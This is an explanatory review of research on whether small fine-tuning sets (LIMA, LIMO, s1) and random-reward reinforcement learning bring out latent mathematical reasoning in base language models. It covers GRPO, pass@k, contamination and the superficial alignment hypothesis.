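# Minimal-data and spurious-reward training as evidence of latent reasoning ability in base language models

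## What it means for a model to have a skill it does not show

Minimal-data training and spurious-reward training both change a language model but seem to teach it almost nothing. In minimal-data training, researchers train the model on about a thousand worked solutions, or on a single problem. In spurious-reward training, they have the model answer many problems and give rewards that are unrelated to correctness or negatively correlated with it. Both methods have raised scores on mathematics tests by surprising amounts. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) randomly rewarded answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. Its score on a standard set of 500 problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers.

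Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, which suggests that any skill a model gains from them came from its earlier training. In June 2025 Shao and colleagues suggested that training was somehow surfacing useful reasoning from pretraining. They were more guarded in their revised abstract of February 2026, warning that random rewards can produce large gains that do not reflect genuine improvements in capability. A model can score higher on an old test without being able to solve more new problems, and most of the dispute is about this difference.

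A skill is latent when a model's parameters already allow it to solve new problems of some kind but its ordinary answers do not show this. Elicitation means bringing out such a skill through prompting, sampling many answers or light training. The problems must be new because a model can reproduce an answer from its training text without being able to solve problems of that kind.

### From raw text to worked answers

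A language model starts as a network with random parameters. Pretraining adjusts them by having the network predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the most likely continuation may be an answer, or it may be more of the question. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the base model Llama3.1-8B the opening words of a competition problem. The model completed them into a different problem, added five multiple-choice options and answered that problem.

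Many developers now end pretraining with a distinct stage called mid-training. *OctoThinker* (2025) notes that the term has no agreed definition, and describes the stage as using less computation and text than pretraining but more than later training. According to *ReMiT* (2026), the text usually shifts from general web pages towards code, science and reasoning material, while the learning rate, which governs the size of each adjustment to the model, falls to nearly zero. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) reports that the mixture often includes instruction-formatted text as well. A model described as "base" may therefore already have been trained on many worked solutions, laid out as questions and answers, before anyone sets out to train it to reason.

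Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Trainers supply example questions with answers, and the model learns to reproduce the answers token by token. If the examples are requests and helpful replies, the result is an instruction-tuned model, which often has "Instruct" in its name. Trainers typically wrap each request in a chat template, a fixed set of markers and instructions. A base model's training data may not have included that template, and the model can do worse with it than without it.

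In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers, a program compares each final answer with the known correct answer, and training makes the rewarded answers more probable. The only information from outside the model is one reward per answer. By contrast, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can teach the model methods it lacked, because every token of the training examples comes from outside.

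### One group of four answers

Most of the reward studies use GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model writes a group of complete answers, or rollouts, and each receives a reward. GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

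Suppose the model writes four answers to one question and the checker returns 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. The update makes the two correct answers more probable and the two wrong ones less probable. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a muddled step in a solution that still reaches the correct answer is reinforced along with the good steps.

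How far the probabilities move depends on the step size. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, work with a simplified rule: multiply a token's old probability by *e* raised to the step size times the token's average advantage, then rescale so that the options add up to one. If that product is +0.1, the token becomes about 10.5% more probable before rescaling. At −0.1 it becomes about 9.5% less probable. These are nudges, and a training run applies hundreds of them. (The full algorithm also clips large changes in probability and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.)

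Each answer is compared only with the others in its group. If just one of the four is correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training therefore reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare in the group. If all four are correct, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) points out.

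With a truthful reward, GRPO cannot learn from a problem until the model solves it at least once unaided. If the model gets a problem right once in 200 tries, a group of four attempts has about a 2% chance of containing a success, and a group of 64, the size in *DeepSeekMath*, has about a 27% chance. The need for an initial success is a fair general reason to think of RLVR as elicitation, but it isn't conclusive, because many small training steps might add up to solutions that the starting model would practically never have written.

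### One try or many

The usual accuracy measure is pass@1, the share of problems a model gets right with one sampled answer. Pass@k is the share for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the model has probability p of solving a problem in one try, its probability of solving it at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, print three programming problems on which their model's single-try chances were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Treated as a three-question test, they give these scores:

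| | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Middling problem | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Hard problem | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Average (pass@k) | 36% | 63% | 80% |

In practice p is unknown, and putting an observed success rate into the formula gives a biased estimate. The 2021 paper instead samples n answers (200 in its experiments), counts the c correct ones, and calculates the probability that a random k of the n answers include at least one correct one.

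Success on a single try and success within many tries can rank models in opposite orders. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical example in which one model has chances of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9 of solving three problems on each try, and another has chances of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. With one try per problem, the first model solves 53% of the problems on average and the second solves 13%. With 20 tries, the second leads by 84% to 67%, because it has at least a 5% chance per try on every problem, while the first has only a 0.1% chance on one of them.

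Pass@k is useful for telling elicitation from learning. Training that only makes existing solutions more common should raise pass@1 and leave pass@k at large k roughly unchanged. *DeepSeekMath* reported a similar pattern early on, with reinforcement learning improving the majority vote among K answers but not pass@K. However, the training started from an instruction-tuned model, so the result is weak evidence about base models.

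With enough tries, a model may hit a short numerical answer by accident, and with an astronomical number, even random typing would produce a valid solution. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) manually checked a base model's solutions to the 25 grade-school word problems it solved in fewer than 5% of its samples, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. On a much harder competition, they found one for five out of six problems, with one ambiguous case left out. The samples are small, but they suggest that guessing is not the main source of success at the values of k in use, which run from the tens to about a thousand.

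### The tests and the models

Four tests recur in this literature. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems that *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) drew uniformly at random from the test set of MATH, a large collection of competition problems. AMC is a set of 83 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, which are contests for school students. AIME 2024 contains the 30 problems set that year in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a harder contest for strong AMC entrants. AIME 2025 contains the next year's 30, which postdate the knowledge cutoff of every model that Shao and colleagues tested, so it is the closest of the four to an unseen test. One problem is worth 0.2 percentage points on MATH-500, about 1.2 on AMC and 3.3 on either AIME, so a few lucky answers on an AIME test can look like progress.

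The models come mostly from four families. Qwen2.5 is a general-purpose family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Qwen2.5-Math is a related family with extra pretraining on mathematics. Llama 3 comes from Meta. OLMo 2 comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data, so outsiders can check what the model was trained on. OLMo 2 also went through mid-training on selected high-quality text, as *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes. A suffix such as "7B" gives the number of parameters in billions.

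### Five explanations for a large gain

A model whose score jumps after very little training may have had a latent skill, meaning it could already solve such problems by a method it rarely used. Training would then have made it use that method often.

Higher scores after training may also come from better formatting. The official prompt for Qwen2.5-Math tells the model to put its final answer in a box, and a checker that looks for the box can mark a correct solution wrong if the box is missing. Training that teaches the model to use the box, or to stop once it has answered, will raise the score without improving the model's mathematics.

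Test questions or their answers may already have been in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. Light training may then only make the model better at retrieving them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) explains the gains from spurious rewards this way, as a switch from reasoning to memorised shortcuts.

The gain may also depend on a behavior specific to one model family. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 answers and predicted the output without running the code, which Shao and colleagues call code reasoning. They found nothing comparable in OLMo2-7B. A reward that makes code reasoning more frequent may therefore help Qwen2.5-Math without helping other models.

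Finally, the training may have supplied the information. A thousand worked solutions contain a lot of mathematics, and Yue and colleagues argue that distillation (SFT on a stronger model's answers) can teach the base model reasoning patterns it lacked.

Each explanation leads to different expectations:

| Explanation | Freshly written problems | Other model families | A better prompt, without training | Repeated sampling before training |
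|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent skill, rarely used | The gain persists | A gain wherever pretraining built a similar skill | May recover much of the gain | Sound solutions appear, including to new problems |
| Badly handled format or prompt | The gain persists | A gain wherever the starting format is equally poor | Recovers nearly all of it | Correct answers are common once the checker can read them |
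| Remembered test answers | The gain disappears | A gain only in families that read the same questions | May help on the old test only | Correct answers to old problems, far fewer to new ones |
| Habit of one family | The gain persists where the habit suits the problem | No gain, or a loss | A request for the habit helps that family alone | Answers that use the habit are correct more often |
| Information from the training | The gain persists if the lesson generalises | A gain in any family able to absorb the lesson | Recovers little | Even many samples fall short of the trained model |

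The cleanest test for memory is to give a model problems it cannot have seen. Wu and colleagues use such problems to determine whether spurious rewards work on Qwen because of contamination or because Qwen is strong at mathematics. They reason that if strength were the cause, spurious rewards should still work on the new problems. This inference holds only if the new problems require the same skill as the old ones. A gain in algebra and geometry could fail to carry over to long sums for reasons unrelated to memory.

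If only Qwen models improve, then code reasoning, contamination and a latent skill that other developers never built would each explain the difference between model families equally well. But whether only Qwen models improve is disputed. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues report similar gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, and argue that contamination alone cannot account for them.

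Trying a better prompt is the easiest way to check whether a gain in score requires training, and the result can seriously undermine claims about what training taught the model. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by the *Spurious Rewards* team, reports that an irrelevant passage of text in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. The passage could hardly have taught the model mathematics, but the result does not show whether it brought out an existing skill, avoided a bad format or helped the model recall answers it had already seen.

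Repeated sampling can show that training added little, because the base model could already produce the correct answers, but it doesn't distinguish answers the model remembered from answers it reasoned out. High pass@k on MATH-500 is therefore weak evidence of latent skill unless something else rules out contamination.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Code reasoning is a habit of one model family and may well be a real skill in that family, in which case the mistake is extending the finding to base models in general. A 20-point gain on a single test can come partly from boxed answers, partly from memorization, and partly from better mathematics.

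## LIMA: a thousand examples turn a base model into an assistant

The argument that light training only brings out what a model learned in pretraining began with chat assistants rather than mathematics. In *LIMA*, published in May 2023, Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model LLaMA on exactly 1,000 prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. People who compared the resulting assistant with commercial ones often liked its answers at least as much.

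### Choosing the examples and judging the answers

Community websites supplied 750 of the examples: 400 from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote another 200 and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. From Stack Exchange they kept only highly rated answers of moderate length, and dropped any that were written in the first person or referred to other answers, since an assistant would not write that way. The prompts therefore varied widely while the answers shared one style. The whole set came to about 750,000 tokens, an average of about 750 per example.

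The researchers assembled 300 new prompts and sampled one answer to each from LIMA and from five other assistants. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answer with another assistant's and picked the better one or called it a tie. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58% and DaVinci003's in 65%. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. The crowd workers preferred GPT-4's answer to LIMA's in 57% of cases. LIMA beat a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. When the researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers, they found 25 excellent, 19 acceptable and 6 that failed to meet the prompt's requirements.

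None of the five models compared with LIMA was the original LLaMA with a carefully written prompt, so the comparison shows how good the finished assistant was but not how much the 1,000 examples contributed.

Zhou and colleagues then varied the training data, using a smaller LLaMA with seven billion parameters and asking ChatGPT to grade its answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples from each source, Stack Exchange's varied questions led to higher scores than wikiHow's uniform "how to" questions, though the researchers concede that the two sites differ in other ways too. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the score by half a point. Using up to 16 times as many examples did not improve it.

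That last result became the most influential, but it needs careful interpretation because the top grade on ChatGPT's scale calls for headings, bullet points or numbered lists. A plateau on that scale could reflect little more than the model having finished learning how to lay out an answer.

A test with dialogues is better evidence for elicitation. All 1,000 training examples were single exchanges, and in six of ten live conversations LIMA failed to follow a prompt within three turns. The researchers added 30 dialogues and trained again from the base model. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues could hardly teach a model to converse from nothing. The change is large, though ten conversations are a small sample.

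### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explain their results with the "superficial alignment hypothesis." It holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" in conversation with people. A base model was trained on forum posts, news stories, exam papers and much else, and can continue text in any of these styles. On this view, fine-tuning trains it to write in the style of a helpful reply.

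The hypothesis claims that a model's knowledge and capabilities come from pretraining, and that fine-tuning merely selects a style of answering. The first claim can be true even if the second is false. Suppose fine-tuning brings out a latent skill, such as setting up equations before calculating. The skill would have come from pretraining, but fine-tuning would have changed how the model solves problems as well as how it writes up solutions. So evidence that fine-tuning changes more than style doesn't count against latent skill, nor does evidence that it changes style count in favour.

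Zhou and colleagues reason that if the hypothesis is correct, a small set of examples should be enough to tune a model. But success with a small set would not prove the hypothesis, because those examples might also teach the model something new, and whether they are "enough" depends on what one measures.

### Preferred answers and correct answers

People comparing two chat replies respond to tone, layout and apparent helpfulness as well as to correctness, which they may never check. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) describes a case in which GPT-4o, acting as the judge, preferred the less accurate model. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the base model Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of GSM8K's test problems and the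 mathematics copy 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's comparison prompt, it preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24% of the time.

The judge was a model, GPT-4o, and human graders might have noticed more of the errors. Preferences also don't always reverse the accuracy ranking. On questions that require combining two facts, GPT-4o preferred the copy with specific training, which was also more accurate. But preferences can rank a model with 14.7% accuracy far above one with 46.5%, so settling whether reasoning ability is latent requires checking whether the answers are correct.

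### Three examples and no training

If fine-tuning only selects a style, a good prompt should be able to select it too. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, first examined where a chat model differs from its base model. They had the chat version of Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 prompts. At each position in each answer, they gave the base model the preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. That token was the base model's first choice in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The tokens that differed most were largely stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and the openings of safety warnings.

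These percentages can overstate the base model's reasoning ability, because at every position it is given the chat model's preceding words. Once a solution opens with the right equation, the next fifty tokens are fairly predictable, and they all count as agreement between the two models even if the base model would never have written the equation. In a 200-token answer, 7.8% is about 16 tokens, and one of them may determine whether the answer is right.

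The team's prompting method, URIAL, avoids this problem because the base model writes the whole answer. It places a set of instructions and three example exchanges, 1,011 tokens in all, before the user's question, and changes no parameters. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, safety and other qualities. The base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, compared with 4.44 for the developer's fine-tuned version. Llama-2-7B's average rose from 2.90 with a plain template to 4.33 with URIAL, slightly below the official chat model's 4.47. Lin and colleagues warn, however, that tasks such as mathematics and coding may still require fine-tuning.

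The near-parity did not hold up well on other models. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. Llama-3-8B scored 5.75 with URIAL, while its official instruction-tuned version scored 7.86. The base version of GPT-4 scored 6.50 with URIAL, compared with 8.99 for the released GPT-4. URIAL's scores were much lower on second turns, perhaps because its examples contain only one turn each.

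Zhao and colleagues also found that a good part of URIAL's success came from how it generates text, which is by always taking the most probable token and penalising repetition. With the same settings and no examples, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first turns, against 7.00 with the full prompt. The base model was therefore already a passable assistant without examples, which favours the pretraining claim. But the official models scored higher, so their longer training may have added something, and all these scores come from judges rating chat responses.

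### Reasoning scores keep rising with more examples

Raghavendra and colleagues put the question to tests with marked answers. They fine-tuned base models on growing numbers of GSM8K solutions, up to the full 7,500, and found that accuracy followed a power law:

accuracy = a × (number of examples)^(1/b)

For Llama-3-8B the fitted values are a = 19.47 and b = 7.66, so doubling the examples multiplies accuracy by about 1.09. The fitted curves for the three smaller models give these accuracies:

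| Base model | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 7,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 36% | 48% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 33% | 49% |
| Llama-2-7B | 10% | 15% | 22% |

Accuracy keeps improving throughout the range, including past a thousand examples, though a power law must eventually fail because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Memorized test answers don't easily explain the trend, because Llama-3-8B improved similarly on GSM1k, a newer problem set that other researchers built to check for contamination.

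To find out what was improving, the researchers had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full training set. Much of the later gain therefore came from something other than better formatting. The paper also reports that, across models, total mistakes on a mathematics test correlate with reasoning errors (r² = 0.98), but the correlation with formatting errors is nearly as high (0.93), so this adds little to the evidence from the error counts.

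The result is evidence against the style claim and against the idea that a few examples are enough to achieve everything fine-tuning can. It is weaker evidence against the pretraining claim. More examples might teach the model new methods or make it use its existing methods more reliably, and performance could rise in either case. The table also shows how much depends on pretraining, since Llama-3-8B does better after 100 examples than Llama-2-7B does after 7,500.

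The pretraining claim is too strong about facts, though. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 100 news events that happened after its knowledge cutoff, and its accuracy on direct questions about them rose from 8% to 65%. A version fine-tuned first on multi-step questions reached 81%.

### Measuring how much an adaptation adds

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "superficial", which Zhou and colleagues never defined. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as what a base model gains from changes to its final layer alone, which turns internal states into token probabilities. In a seven-billion-parameter model, such changes reduced the toxicity score from 0.77 to zero but raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics only from 3.7% to 14.0%. This definition therefore covers avoiding toxic output but not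 most mathematical ability.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason to single out the final layer. They propose to measure the length of the instructions needed to adapt the model, wherever those instructions act. In their notation, T is a task, δ a target score and θ the model's parameters:

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

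The hypothesis then becomes that many tasks that would otherwise require a very long program need only a short one if it can use a pretrained model. The paper sets no threshold for "short".

Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers built programs that contained a prompt, a compressed set of training examples, or a small set of added parameters, and recorded the best score at each length. Each program's length is an upper limit on the true minimum for its score. On GSM8K, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% with an empty prompt. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. One of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs barely improved on that. As a control, the researchers applied the same methods to a smaller model, Olmo3-7B, with random parameters. It never scored above 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the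 pretrained version.

A course in arithmetic would not fit into 545 bytes, even though the program can use the model's own predictions to compress its text. That nearly rules out the adaptation itself as the source of the mathematics. Contamination or a repaired answer format could still explain the gain, and the format may account for much of the jump from below 30%.

Program lengths vary greatly with the model and the target. SmolLM3, which has three billion parameters, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score. Instruction-tuned versions came close to their best scores with about 1.25 kilobytes, though their tuning had included GSM8K's training problems.

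Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report an even smaller number in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained 13 numbers, 26 bytes in total, that shift a model's existing parameters along fixed directions. Training them with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers raised it to 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model learns from a reward which features of an answer matter, whereas training on a worked solution makes it absorb every detail.

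This is weaker evidence about base models than it looks, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been instruction-tuned and, as the paper acknowledges, may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The starting score is also uncertain. Elsewhere the paper lists the model's GSM8K score before this training as 88.2%, a figure from an earlier study. From that baseline, training 13 parameters adds less than four percentage points.

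A small adaptation can still change a model's early layers. *Represented but misread* (2026) traces one effect of post-training to those layers, where it altered how the model related a question to a text and affected the quality of its judgments. The paper concludes that the hypothesis fits how models represent a text better than it fits the model as a whole.

### What later work took from LIMA

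LIMA gave good evidence that a strong base model needs few examples to become an assistant whose replies people like. It did not test whether the base model had a reasoning skill, or whether a thousand examples could bring one out. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) restated the idea for competition mathematics. They described LIMA's achievement as one of format and style, but kept the inference that if a few examples are enough, the ability must already have been there.

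That inference is riskier for mathematics than for chat, because a long worked solution demonstrates a method at every step, while a polite reply to a question about cooking demonstrates only a tone. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself. Using few examples does not rule this out, particularly when a stronger model wrote them.

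## LIMO and s1: about a thousand worked solutions and competition mathematics

In early 2025 two teams extended LIMA's approach from chat to competition mathematics. Ye and colleagues created LIMO by fine-tuning a model on 817 worked solutions. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used exactly 1,000 in *s1*. Both teams started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model, and reported that their fine-tuned models solved more than half of the AIME 2024 problems. Each team took this as a sign that the model had already acquired the ability to reason during pretraining.

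### Choosing the problems and writing the solutions

Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources. Most were competition mathematics, but the pool also included science olympiad questions, law and logic exams, crossword clues and 182 questions from Stanford's doctoral exams in probability. For each question, Google's Gemini Flash Thinking generated a reasoning trace (a long record of working) followed by a solution. The team removed questions whose wording overlapped with the tests.

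They then cut the pool in three stages. First, they dropped failed requests and badly formatted items, which left 51,581 questions. Next, two Qwen2.5 models, including the one they planned to train, attempted every question, and the team discarded any that either solved, leaving 24,496. Finally, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted the questions by subject, and the team repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew a question from it, favouring those with long traces. They took 384 of the final thousand from sources they especially trusted, such as past AIME papers.

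The finished set contains 4.7 million tokens, about six times as many as LIMA's thousand examples. Claude judged only 53.6% of the solutions correct, which the team accepted because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, or about 7 GPU hours, compared with 394 GPU hours for training on all 59,000 examples.

Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems. They discarded those that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved within a few attempts, and kept only problems on which much stronger models, including DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, also had low success rates. They then sampled across topics and difficulty levels to reduce the set to 817. Candidate solutions came from official answer keys, human experts and several models, including R1. From the solutions with correct answers, they chose those with clear organisation, fuller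 explanation at the difficult points and frequent checking.

These details describe the first version of LIMO, from February 2025, which scored the widely quoted 57.1% on AIME 2024. In July 2025 Ye and colleagues released a second version with a revised paper, a new set of 800 examples and a new model.

### The scores before and after

The two papers report these results, in percent. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions.

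| | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, as Ye and colleagues measured it | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 |
| LIMO | 57.1 | 94.8 | 66.7 |
| Starting model, as Muennighoff and colleagues measured it | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

LIMO's abstract reports an improvement from 6.5% to 57.1% on AIME. The 6.5% is what the starting model scored after Ye and colleagues trained it on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions from a collection called NuminaMath, which made it worse. The abstract's average improvement of 40.5 points over ten tests uses the same comparison. Measured from the starting model, the average rose by 22.9 points, from 49.9% to 72.8%.

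The two starting scores on AIME differ by ten points partly because the teams measured them differently. Ye and colleagues averaged over 16 sampled answers per problem, while Muennighoff and colleagues took a single answer, which is noisy on 30 problems. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) retested the public models with eight answers per problem and measured 14.6% for the starting model, 53.8% for LIMO and 35.8% for s1. LIMO's gain therefore held up well. The s1 model still more than doubled the starting score, but scored about 20 points below its published result.

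### What budget forcing adds

Budget forcing controls how long a model reasons. A model like s1 writes a reasoning trace, then a marker that ends the trace, then its answer. To shorten the reasoning, the researchers insert the marker early, and the model has to answer with whatever it has worked out so far. To prolong it, they block the marker and append "Wait", and the model continues reasoning. In one example, s1 counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to end its trace. After "Wait", it rechecked the letters and found three.

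Fine-tuning alone raised the AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%, a gain of seven problems. Making the model continue up to four times gained two more. The benefit levelled off at about six continuations, and forcing the model to continue too often can send it into repetitive loops. The word used to prompt each continuation made little difference. With two continuations, using "Wait" gained one problem over "Hmm" or "Alternatively".

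Budget forcing changes no parameters, so those two extra problems are a clear case of elicitation. But the answers came from the fine-tuned model, so they are little evidence of what Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could do before fine-tuning. Muennighoff and colleagues also took a majority vote over 64 answers per question from the starting model, which still scored lower than s1. A majority vote selects only the most common answer, though, so it could miss a correct answer that appeared a few times among the 64.

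### The LIMO hypothesis

Ye and colleagues claim that reasoning can emerge from "minimal but precisely orchestrated demonstrations" if the model already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining and the examples show it how to use that knowledge. The examples do this by setting out every step and encouraging the model to reason at length. When both conditions hold, they argue, the number of examples needed does not depend on how hard the task is. This goes well beyond LIMA's superficial alignment hypothesis, which was about the style of a reply.

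To support the first condition, the LIMO paper notes that Llama 2's entire training text was 1.8 trillion tokens, whereas Llama 3 used 3.7 trillion for mathematical reasoning alone. The paper also tests the condition by training an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the LIMO examples. This model has the same architecture and number of parameters as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but less and poorer mathematics and code in its pretraining. After identical fine-tuning, the older model scored 10.0% on AIME 2024, against 57.1% for the newer one, and 60.4% on MATH-500, against 94.8%.

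The experiment shows that 817 examples are not enough by themselves and that earlier training matters a great deal. It is less useful for deciding whether the skill was latent. Qwen2.5 might have had the skill before fine-tuning, or it might only have had enough background to learn it quickly, and either would produce the gap between the two generations.

### An instruction-tuned starting point

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is instruction-tuned, so it is not strictly a base model. The LIMO, s1 and *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* papers all call it one, but they use the term for the model from which their training started. According to Muennighoff and colleagues, it generally matched or beat Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter version at mathematics. Some of the reasoning ability that LIMO and s1 brought out may therefore have come from instruction tuning rather than pretraining.

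A defender of the LIMO hypothesis can reasonably answer that the skill was latent in the model before the last thousand examples, whichever earlier stage put it there. But that answer is no longer a claim about pretraining specifically. The comparison with Qwen1.5 can't show that pretraining was responsible, because the two generations also had different instruction tuning.

The reliance on Qwen raises a similar problem. Sun and colleagues chose a Qwen model partly because others had used it. They also note earlier findings that Qwen models check their work and backtrack without special training, while Llama models do not. If so, a thousand examples may have strengthened a habit that Qwen already had. The s1 team later extended its revised recipe to other model sizes, but *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes these as Qwen models too. Llama can learn from long solutions.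 DeepSeek trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama on R1's output, and Muennighoff and colleagues list its AIME 2024 score as 57.1%. But that training used 800,000 examples, so it does not show that Llama could have reached the same score with a thousand.

### Solutions from a stronger model

The number of examples is a poor measure of how much training teaches. The s1 solutions average about 4,700 tokens, long enough to show a problem-solver trying an approach, noticing a mistake and starting again. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could argue that 545 bytes were too few to teach arithmetic, but that argument doesn't apply to the 4.7 million tokens of worked reasoning in s1.

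Who writes the solutions matters too. A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues had R1 write new traces for the same 1,000 questions and repeated the training. The new model, s1.1, scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 without budget forcing, compared with 50.0% for s1. On AIME 2025 the difference was much larger, 50.0% against 26.7%. In their repeated runs on the 2024 problems, Sun and colleagues also found a large difference, 56.3% against 35.8%. The questions and the starting model were the same, so the improvement must have come from R1's solutions.

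Budget forcing had no effect on s1.1's AIME scores in either year. This may be because the model had already learned from R1's traces to keep checking its work, which is what "Wait" had prompted s1 to do.

These results fit Yue and colleagues' general argument that distillation from a stronger model teaches the student something new. They don't prove it, because a clearer demonstration could also be better at bringing out a skill the student already has. Ye and colleagues take that second view, describing good solutions as "cognitive templates" that show a model how to use what it knows. Knowing which parts of a solution the student needs would help decide between the two views.

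### Does the choice of examples matter?

Both teams credit their results to careful selection. Muennighoff and colleagues compared their thousand examples with three other sets of a thousand from the same pool. Training on the selected set gave 50.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 36.7% for a random set and 26.7% for a set spread evenly across subjects, which was the same as the starting model's score. The set with the longest traces also did worse than the selected one, though the 95% confidence interval for the difference reached zero. Training on the full pool of 59,000 gave 53.3%, but the interval ran from 13 points worse to 20 points better for the full-pool model, which is too wide to show that the other 58,000 examples were useless.

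The differences were far smaller on MATH-500, where every version scored between 90.4% and 93.0%, compared with 84.0% for the starting model. Almost any thousand traces therefore produced most of the gain on this easier test.

Ye and colleagues varied the quality of the solutions and the difficulty of the problems separately. To test quality, they graded solutions to 500 problems on a five-level scale of organisation, explanation and checking. Training on the best solutions rather than the worst raised scores by about 15 points on AIME 2024 and 12 on MATH-500. To test difficulty, they trained on three sets of 500 problems, all with solutions by R1. The model trained on past AIME problems scored 51.5% on AIME 2024, about 16 points more than the one trained on easy problems from MATH. Even the easy problems therefore led to a score of about 35%, roughly double the starting model's.

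Sun and colleagues found much less benefit from selection. They took R1 solutions from a public collection, kept only those with correct final answers, and drew 1,000 long ones evenly from seven branches of mathematics, without the elaborate filtering of LIMO or s1. The resulting model averaged 55.7% on AIME 2024, between the scores of LIMO and s1.1. Even when the researchers used the harder AIME test questions to pick similar training problems, the average rose only to 56.0%.

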